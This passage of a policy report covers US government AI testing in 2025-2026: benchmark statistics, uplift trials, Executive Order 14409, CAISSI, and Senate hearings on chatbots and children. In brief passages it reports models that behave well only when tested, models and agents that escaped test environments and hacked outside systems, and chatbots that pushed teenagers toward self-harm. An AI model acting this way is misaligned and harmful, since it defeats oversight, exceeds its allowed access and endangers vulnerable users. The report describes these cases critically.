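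Most models are somewhere in between. A model might get half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With one attempt at each question, the margin would be about 4 points for generalized accuracy and 2.4 points for benchmark accuracy. With ten attempts at each, the margins would fall to about 3.3 and 0.8 points. Further attempts would make the benchmark figure almost exact, but the margin for generalized accuracy would not fall below about 3.2 points unless the testers added more questions.

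This may matter for the ExploitBench scores. Their standard errors are about what nearly 2,000 independent results would give, for example 41 vulnerabilities with 16 checks each, attempted three times. But the checks on one vulnerability aren't independent, because a model that manages to run its own code has usually passed several easier checks first. Mythos Preview's 16-point lead over GPT-5.5 on these vulnerabilities is hard to explain by chance, but a standard error of one point greatly understates the uncertainty about how large its lead would be on other flaws in Chrome.

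AI 800-3 mainly suggests using generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. Like item response theory, the method estimates each question's difficulty together with each AI model's ability. It often gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions. NIST tried it on 22 AI models and three public benchmarks.

The method showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the models. The difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers did little to predict which questions were hard for the models. The models also averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. A model tended to get a given table question consistently right or wrong, while its answers to the same fallacy question varied more. A user who asks again is therefore more likely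 to get a different answer on a fallacy question.

The margin of 4 points in the example does not account for mistakes in the answer key, questions that a model saw during training, or the effect of a better prompt. It also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 600 questions were 60 groups of ten near-copies, they would provide little more information than 60 questions, and the margin would be closer to 13 points. Models can also score well by taking shortcuts that do not require the skill being tested.

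Above all, the margin does not show whether the test measures the right thing. Experts usually write or select the questions in a safety benchmark, so they are seldom a random sample of what dangerous users would ask. NIST published a separate draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests were "only beginning to emerge".

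### DualChem

In October 2026, the center's work with the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a 600-question test of dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the center announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, experts selected questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctorates checked them.

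Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous. For instance, someone asking how to synthesize a protein could be making a medicine or a poison.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. If the margin from the earlier example applies, chance can't explain the 17-point gap. But experts selected these questions, so the margin shows only how much the scores might vary on questions selected similarly.

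In the results on safeguards, the models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as one that might be dual-use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This suggests that training models to identify dangerous questions won't be enough to stop them from answering.

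Scale kept the questions secret so that developers could not train on them. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could build such tests "over and over again" for other subjects, with the government judging the results and making policy. Scale makes money by building tests, so it has an interest in that arrangement. The arrangement would also suit a small government office that has expertise on weapons but not enough staff to write thousands of questions.

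Sehwag said her team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. DualChem measures that only indirectly. A model that gets 67% of the questions right can clearly supply some chemistry knowledge, but a novice might have found the same answers in a textbook, or might not know how to use them.

### Measuring uplift

Researchers need human participants to measure uplift directly. On November 24, 2026, the center, by then called CAISSI, published a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22, 2027, so the draft was not yet final guidance at the end of 2026.

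Uplift studies usually follow the design of a medical trial. Researchers randomly choose which volunteers may use the model, so the two groups should be similar in skill and motivation, and a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

**An invented example:** 200 people without laboratory training try to write a workable plan for a harmless experiment. Of the 100 who may use a model, 40 succeed. Of the 100 who may use only a search engine, 25 succeed. The uplift is 40% − 25% = 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

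√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.065,

which gives a 95% interval from about 2 to 28 points.

The model probably helped, but this trial can't show whether it helped a little or a lot. The interval runs from 2 points, where about one person in 50 succeeds because of the model, to 28 points, where more than one in four does. To halve its width, the researchers would need about four times as many people. Small effects would take even more people to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30%, they would need roughly 1,250 people in each group.

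The result also depends on what the other group may use. If that group had used an older AI model instead of a search engine, 35 of its members might have succeeded, and the uplift would have been only 5 points. Both figures would be correct. A security official deciding whether a new model adds to the danger would want to compare it with models people already have, while someone asking how much AI as a whole has changed the danger would prefer the comparison with a search engine.

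Some people in the first group may also ignore the model. If only 75 of the 100 used it, and access made no difference to the other 25, the average uplift among those who used it would be 15 / 0.75 = 20 points. A determined attacker would presumably use the model, so the higher figure may be the better measure of the danger. But the researchers can't estimate this by comparing users with non-users, because the people who chose to use the model may already have been more capable.

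The hardest part is choosing the task. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so they pick a harmless task that requires similar skills. An expert has to judge how similar it is, which no statistical method can determine. Trials also take time. The center assessed GLM-5.2 in about three weeks, whereas a laboratory study with hundreds of people could easily take months, and by then the developer might have released a better model.

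Even so, a well-run trial provides evidence that benchmarks can't. The same design could also measure harm to users, although running such a trial with children would raise serious ethical problems.

### Tests with hidden data

NIST also opened a testing program outside the center. In July 2026, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which hides its test data from the developers whose models it scores. Outside organizations can supply a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST (2026) plans to publish the scores on a leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of each result.

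The program launched with three tests and results from a single model. In the tests, models interpret images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's launch notice (2026). NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, including some with sensitive, unclassified government data, but says the timing depends on its own capacity and on how many organizations take part.

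The center tests what the secretary and the White House consider important for national security, whereas AITE lets others choose the subject. A hospital, for example, could offer its own scans and learn which model reads them best. In the early phases, NIST will pick datasets that promise a large benefit and are easy to add, and it will test models in the order they arrive. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can decline.

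### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can miss problems that appear only in ordinary use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. A model may answer the same question differently on different days, and users do things that testers did not think of. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well only during tests would pass most evaluations.

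Their report, NIST AI 800-4, is the center's main publication on monitoring. It is a survey of problems, not a set of instructions. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
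- operations: whether the service stays available and consistent
- human factors: how people and the system affect each other
- security: attacks and misuse
- compliance: laws, rules and standards
- large-scale impacts: broader effects on people's lives

Rao and colleagues found gaps in all of them. Companies share little information about incidents, and researchers have few good methods for detecting deceptive behavior in AI systems or tracking how a person and a system influence each other over time. Human factors monitoring could detect the gradual harm to young chatbot users that short tests miss. But the report does not specify who should do the monitoring or how often, and experts at the workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance.

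NIST addressed part of this in May 2026 at a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. It defined incidents broadly to include harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, as well as cyberattacks on AI systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's November bulletin on the findings, lists areas for future work, such as collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, the companies that use their models, and users. For example, a company that rents a model and sells it as a chatbot may not know whether it or the developer has to investigate when something goes wrong.

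### Testing what the government buys

The center's March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, may have more practical effect than the center's guidance. It concerns USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI tools for tasks such as writing code and summarizing documents. GSA says the aim is to test systems before agencies use them in their work. The center will choose benchmarks, explain the results and do hands-on testing, MeriTalk reports.

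Such tests have to fit the job, because a benefits office cannot tell from a model's score in competition mathematics whether it can summarize a claimant's file without leaving out a deadline. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the center will therefore help agencies measure performance, security and functionality in realistic tasks. It will also help write guidelines for testing systems before use and develop tools for checking how well they work afterward.

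The government has more leverage over developers as a customer than through voluntary testing. An agency can refuse to buy a model that does badly, which gives a developer that wants federal contracts a reason to fix the problem for all its customers. However, NIST did not announce a minimum score, so each agency may still decide how much a poor result matters. The announcement also does not list privacy among the qualities to measure, although federal employees may well enter the public's personal information into these tools.

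## June to December 2026: Classified tests, unpublished results and White House influence

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, four weeks after the Commerce Department announced its latest testing agreements. The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, the power to decide which AI models are unusually good at hacking, and gave Commerce a consulting role. About a week later, the press reported that the administration had told CAISI, Commerce's own testing center, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

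### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability crosses a classified threshold. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, write a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold.
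2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
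4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

If a developer wants to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1, government testers could start work on September 1. From October, the banks' security staff could use the model to search their own software for flaws before criminals get a similar tool.

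The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum period for the partners, so the developer could release the model to everyone on October 2, leaving the banks almost no time to fix anything.

Trump had rejected a May draft that allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also treats the shorter, 30-day period as a concession to companies. Thirty days is enough for some useful work, but not for a large uplift trial.

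Just Security, a legal analysis site, notes that the order does not expressly state the purpose of the government's access, although press coverage suggests that officials will look for vulnerabilities before the public release. The developer's access terms can require confidentiality and limit how the government uses the model.

The threshold is also based only on hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered even if it could help a novice make a biological weapon, or if it powered a companion chatbot that harms teenagers.

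Most of the rest of the order is about defending computer systems. For example, the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for this in its 2027 budget. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

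### What is left for Commerce

The three lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, about the benchmark and the rules for developers. BGR found that the White House added the secretary to the list of officials to consult only after the May draft. The NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce when deciding whether a particular model is covered. The order does not mention CAISI.

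Under Biden's 2023 order, Commerce was to collect developers' test results, and NIST was to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Trump moved the most sensitive part of that work to the intelligence and security agencies. A good argument for the move is that the NSA's staff know which attacks matter in practice, and the center had already needed their help to judge OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But the NSA, unlike NIST, is not used to explaining its methods in public.

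CAISI kept its own agreements with five developers, and its tests still covered biology and chemistry as well as hacking. A company could therefore have the same model tested under both arrangements. The order contains no instructions on how the NSA and CAISI should divide the work or share their results.

### How voluntary the tests are

Trump's order says it does not authorize a mandatory license or government approval for releasing a model. Developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps: major developers might stay out, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

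On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce required a license for the public distribution of a frontier model, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Companies can't decline this requirement, which Commerce imposed under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The letter's subject line names two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

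Export law presumably applied because people abroad can use a publicly released model. The step was still surprising, because BIS, the department's export bureau, had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce its regulation on model weights. Liccardo called it a "significant new application" of export controls. The business news site PYMNTS reported that the controls blocked Anthropic from releasing its new product, but the Congressional Research Service wrote that the administration had required the company to suspend access to a model.

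The administration then pressured OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, PYMNTS reported. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based". He said this was because officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) similarly describes an administration that had promised to leave the industry alone but was intervening case by case, without clear rules.

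*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, goes further and calls the tests voluntary "in name only". It has a point, because after what happened to Anthropic, a developer has strong reasons to cooperate, whatever the order says about licensing. But licensing systems usually give developers more protection, with published criteria and a way to appeal. Under Trump's order, the criteria are classified, and a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no right to challenge the decision in court.

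### The framework nobody has published

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the benchmark and the framework, which sets rules for participating developers. On August 3, a White House official said the tests were final, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

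Those details drew more interest because Anthropic had disclosed days earlier that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had also reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. The White House invited Anthropic to discuss the new tests, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that talks on the next steps were under way.

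The White House did not plan to release the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on the legal site Lawfare on October 13.

Axios learned that, under one clause, nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. This makes sense because a government cannot get early access to a model that anyone can already download. The clause also means that the framework does little about Chinese open-weight models. A source told Axios that the system depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which China does not care about. The center can still test such models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2.

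Conner lists several questions that the secrecy leaves open, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing would prevent the center from testing covered models with Britain before their release.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the hacking tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Biden's computing threshold was roughly this kind of screen, since a company could work out for itself whether it had to report. The NSA's benchmark should be a much better guide to danger, but a company has to ask the government for the result.

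There are good reasons to classify the test itself. Secrecy keeps its tasks out of training data, and foreign hackers might learn from public tasks which weaknesses worry the NSA. Neither reason applies to the framework's administrative rules, such as who sees the results and how the government selects its trusted partners.

### The halt to capability reports

On June 10, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had directed the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Hsiao's source was a *Wall Street Journal* article that cited several people familiar with the matter.

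The center still published some of its work. NIST released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, five weeks after the news of the halt. That month, the center and the British institute also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On November 24, the center issued its draft on uplift studies.

The most likely explanation is that the halt applied only to reports about American models, since two of the later publications were about Chinese models and the third was about research methods. Officials may also have approved some reports case by case. Either way, the halt was not very strict, because the GLM-5.2 assessment includes comparison scores for Anthropic and OpenAI models.

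It is also hard to say how much the public lost, because the center had never published most of its evaluations before the administration reportedly instructed it not to.

In 2025, the center measured how often the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2 repeated Communist Party narratives. By August 2026, it had also stopped publishing such findings, according to Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna of California. Under the White House's AI Action Plan, the center was to publish them "as appropriate", which gives officials some room to withhold them.

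### For and against publishing results

The main argument for secrecy is that capability reports can help adversaries. If a detailed report shows that a certain model is very good at turning software patches into attacks, a foreign intelligence service learns which model to steal or misuse, and rival developers may learn which abilities are within reach. This is a serious concern for an unreleased model, because few people outside the company would otherwise know what it can do.

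The argument that capability scores are too dangerous to publish is weaker for models that people can already use. Their developers often publish their own scores, and foreign governments can run tests themselves. NIST published Mythos Preview's hacking scores in the GLM-5.2 assessment in July. If officials considered that safe, they can't easily argue that every score must be withheld.

Concern about hackers does not explain the missing propaganda results either, because knowing how often a Chinese model repeats its government's views does not help anyone attack a power station. There may be another explanation, such as a shortage of staff or a wish to avoid friction with Beijing, but the administration has not given one publicly.

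The halt also hurts buyers, who can no longer check developers' published scores against the center's. Officials and the developer can still learn about risks from a secret evaluation, but a hospital or a school district can't use it to choose between two models.

Delaying publication could address part of the security concern. The center could give its findings to the developer first, wait until the company has fixed the weaknesses, and then publish a version without the most sensitive details. The American and British institutes did something similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

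### Two directors and a small budget

The center lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, left in April, four days after becoming director. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason.

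Khanna's letter is inconsistent about Fall. Khanna writes in one passage that Fall resigned and in another refers to reports that the White House "abruptly ousted" both directors. Collins and the Associated Press also describe Fall's departure as a resignation, so the evidence that the White House forced out a director is much stronger for Burns.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director, so the person whom the security agencies consult under Executive Order 14409 also runs the center. This may help the two offices coordinate, but Raman also has to manage the rest of NIST. In August, Khanna cited reporting that the administration was still several weeks from nominating a permanent director. The post was still open in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) article.

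The AP puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Congress had provided up to $10 million in 2024, so the center's funding hadn't grown with its workload. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, $10 million would cover 40 of them and leave nothing for computing power.

OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This is an unusual request from a company whose products the center tests, though such a company has some interest in a stronger federal tester, because one competent office is easier to deal with than many.

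### From CAISI to CAISSI

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, gives the order as the reason the agency was changing its vocabulary. NIST's main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, NIST listed essentially the same tasks for the center that Lutnick had set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The list still included nothing on children or users' privacy.

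The White House announced an accord with the industry on the same day as the order. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By November, his administration had not said how it would check whether they kept their promises, the AP reported.

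The center would be an obvious candidate for that job, since it already has access to models from five leading developers. But testing a model would not show whether a company keeps promises about, for example, how its staff respond to incidents.

Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force. The White House confirmed this to the AP in November and added that he had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks. It did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, so it is unclear how the force will affect the center.

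### Informal reports to the White House

The most serious claim about the center's independence comes from the same AP article, published on November 8. Two former government officials said the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both knew about the continuing discussions but spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their accounts are reasonable evidence that the request happened, but they do not show that anyone has changed a finding.

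The center's formal independence was always limited, although the AP calls it "an independent division" of Commerce. It is part of NIST, whose director answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president. Presidents of both parties have also set the center's priorities.

Informal reporting may leave no record. Congress can at least ask for the order if Lutnick orders a report withheld, but if a White House aide suggests in a phone call that a result is "not ready", staff may drop it without a written decision. A small office without a permanent director is in a weak position to resist such suggestions.

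Critics told the AP that the White House might politicize decisions on cybersecurity or biological weapons, or that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank on science and security, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would shape policy on such powerful institutions.

Others saw closer contact with Trump as an opportunity for the center to gain prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, as presidents propose budgets and agencies tend to listen to an office with the president's attention. The government might also act faster on an alarming result. But Congress decides on the money, and prominence would not make up for a loss of trust. If foreign governments and American buyers suspect that the White House edits the results, even accurate reports become less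 useful to them.

The AP contrasts this arrangement with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and set national standards. The center does not set standards that companies must meet, so its influence depends heavily on what it can tell the public.

### The change to scientific integrity rules

On August 19, the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy, which applies to all its agencies. According to a September letter to Lutnick on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), the department removed commitments to protect data against suppression, delay and alteration, as well as a passage on independent reviews of facilities and methods.

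The change was controversial mainly because of the Census Bureau, which had published an unusual report on noncitizen voting a day earlier. The letter to Lutnick focuses on how political interference could damage economic statistics. But NIST is also part of the department, so the weaker policy presumably applies to AI tests too.

The commitment against suppression and delay would have been the part most relevant to the center, because a tester whose report never appeared could previously have cited it. But the halt to capability reports began in June, while the old policy was still in force. Either officials thought national security justified the halt, or the policy did little to constrain them.

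Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, pointed to two of the protections that remain in his own letter to Lutnick (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). The Information Quality Act requires agencies to maintain the quality, objectivity and integrity of what they share with the public. Trump's 2025 order on "gold standard science" calls for transparency and unbiased peer review. Because the act, as Wyden describes it, covers information that an agency shares, it would help against a distorted report on a model but probably not against a decision to publish nothing.

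### Questions from Congress

Khanna's letter of August 13 is the only one of these letters devoted to the center. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why the two directors had left, why documents about the testing agreements had been removed and why assessments had reportedly been blocked. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and he gave Lutnick until September 1 to respond. The announcement by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), lists the same questions.

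Much of the letter concerned Kimi K3. The American and British testers had found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their evaluations. In August, the model escaped from another organization's test environment and reached the open internet. Khanna argued that the center needed a permanent director at such a time. His use of its July findings as evidence also shows that the center was still doing useful work.

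On October 16, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Lutnick that his department had "failed to produce a single responsive document, communication, or record" and had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She set a new deadline of November 6. The announcement of her letter, House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), does not mention the center. But her committee oversees NIST, so the department's failure to reply matters for anyone who wants answers about AI testing.

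The letters on scientific integrity concern the center less directly. In his letter of October 14, Wyden asked for answers by November 9. He named NIST among the agencies whose data the public relies on but did not mention the center, and his questions were about the department's policy and the Census Bureau. The September 23 letter on the Banking Committee's website is mainly about the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates economic growth.

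Khanna and Lofgren were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena on their own, so Lutnick could ignore their letters at little legal risk. The letters still put specific allegations on the public record, and a future committee majority could demand the documents.

### A proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu and published on October 9, 2026, proposes changes to Executive Order 14409 that would keep its basic design. Liu's main objection is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outside expert is in a position to notice it.

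There may be another conflict of interest. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies in a separate memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, so the NSA is likely to use the models it judges. A model that is good at hacking is useful for the agency's intelligence work, even though it endangers American companies.

Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are outside organizations that do research for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. Examples include a center run by the nonprofit MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centers already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict work for others, so they don't depend on money from AI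 developers.

The assessors would examine a model, and government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use. An extra assessment would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because the research centers already have contracts with the Defense Department.

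Liu's proposal would also have Commerce, through NIST, publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. A rural hospital that wants early access to a covered model now can't find out how to qualify. Large companies with contacts in Washington have an advantage, especially since developers help choose the partners. NIST has done this kind of work for decades, and writing public criteria would not require access to any classified test.

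Outside assessors would probably catch some technical errors, but they would be less independent of the government than of the industry because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay them. A laboratory that depends on the department for its budget may hesitate to criticize the department's benchmark. The assessors' findings could also remain classified, so the plan would improve the tests without necessarily letting the public see more of the results.

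## 2025 to 2026: What Congress proposed on children, privacy and AI testing

Congress first questioned Howard Lutnick about AI testing on January 29, 2025, at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on his nomination as commerce secretary. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order nine days earlier, and several senators asked what would happen to the AI Safety Institute. No one asked about children's safety online, according to the committee's transcript, *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025).

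### Lutnick's confirmation

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told Lutnick that the institute was one of the few uncontroversial parts of AI policy and asked what would replace it. Lutnick answered that the department already had the "gold standard" in cybersecurity guidance and should treat AI the same way. Schatz said he was not attached to having an institute but still didn't know what the government would do instead.

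The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, was much more hostile to the institute. He said it had politicized AI standards by bringing in climate change and misinformation, and asked Lutnick to make sure NIST's guidance was not "simply a Trojan horse for social policy". Lutnick agreed. Cruz's complaint fits NIST's Generative AI Profile better than the institute's two published evaluations, which covered neither subject.

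Other Republicans were friendlier. John Curtis of Utah offered to help if the institute needed "a new life and new legs". Todd Young of Indiana said NIST's work on voluntary standards had to continue in some form.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Lutnick to work with her, Young and Cruz on a version of the institute that everyone could accept. He said he would be delighted to work on AI standards, adding, "it is standards, not safety. They may end up with the exact same concept". Four months later he replaced "safety" with "standards" in the institute's name.

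Lutnick did not address the practical difference between setting standards and testing models. A standard can describe how to test a model and leave the testing to the developer, whereas the institute ran tests itself. Cantwell followed up in writing, asking whether he would support NIST in "developing testing for AI reliability and safety". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Lutnick replied that NIST should ensure American leadership on AI standards and that he would work with her on legislation, but he did not mention testing.

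John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked Lutnick if voluntary standards would be useful for independent evaluations that could check whether an AI product protects sensitive data from leaks. Lutnick again wrote about American leadership in his reply.

He gave a plainer answer to Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. She and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had a bill directing the Commerce Department to issue standards for testing "high-risk, non-defense AI applications". Asked whether he would review it and work with the two senators, he said "Yes." The bill would have given the department a testing role outside national security.

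NIST already had some experience of such work from its long-running tests of facial recognition software, which show, among other things, whether a product is biased. Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Lutnick to keep the tests, but Lutnick promised only to review the program. At the hearing, Markey had also pressed him on algorithms that discriminate, calling for protections that were "not voluntary", and Lutnick had said that working to prevent such discrimination "makes sense".

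### Privacy and the state patchwork

Cantwell told Lutnick that she wanted a federal privacy law with "a strong bright line on the books" instead of a new bureaucracy, but she did not ask him to respond.

Two Republican senators asked Lutnick about privacy in written questions. Roger Wicker of Mississippi wanted one federal standard to replace what he called a costly patchwork of overlapping state laws. Jerry Moran of Kansas said that more than 20 separate privacy laws burdened small businesses and confused consumers. Lutnick told both senators that the department would work with Congress and offer its expertise, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025).

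Wicker and Moran both presented a federal standard as a way to protect consumers and get rid of state laws. Those aims can conflict, because a weak federal standard would get rid of state laws but undermine consumer protection. The same problem later came up with chatbots.

Neither senator mentioned children, nor did the Democrats who asked about AI. The closest anyone came was Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, who asked about high-speed internet in schools. Chatbot harms were already known at the time. Three months earlier, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death.

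### What parents told the Senate

Garcia was one of three parents who testified in September 2025 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Her son Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations on Character.AI. She said chatbots on the platform had drawn him into sexual role play and that one had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist.

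Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16. Raine said Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and came to treat it as his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from talking to his parents. A Texas mother who testified anonymously said her teenage son had started harming himself after using Character.AI. One of its chatbots had suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. She also said the company had tried to force her into private arbitration and cap its liability at $100.

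These accounts come from grieving or injured families, all of whom were in legal disputes with the companies. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death. The accounts don't establish how often such conversations happen, but a court can check saved chats to see what a chatbot wrote. Investigators usually have less evidence than that when they try to find out what influenced a child.

The cases also involve different kinds of product. Character.AI sells invented characters, while ChatGPT is a general assistant that some people use as a friend. A law aimed only at companion chatbots might therefore not have covered the Raine case, which involved ChatGPT.

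### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act, on October 28, 2025. His office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) lists Republican Katie Britt and Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy among the cosponsors.

The bill's best-known provision would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, whereas COPPA protects only children under 13. As introduced, the bill defined a companion as a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Whether a general assistant fits that definition is debatable.

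The bill would also require a wider range of chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials, a direct response to accounts like Garcia's. It would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Those penalties could apply to a general assistant even if the ban on companions did not.

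Companies would also have to check the age of every user, including adults, according to Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. This is the bill's main privacy problem, because a company can't exclude 15-year-olds without checking everyone else's age too. Under the introduced text, asking for a date of birth would not be enough, and the company would need an identity document or another reliable method.

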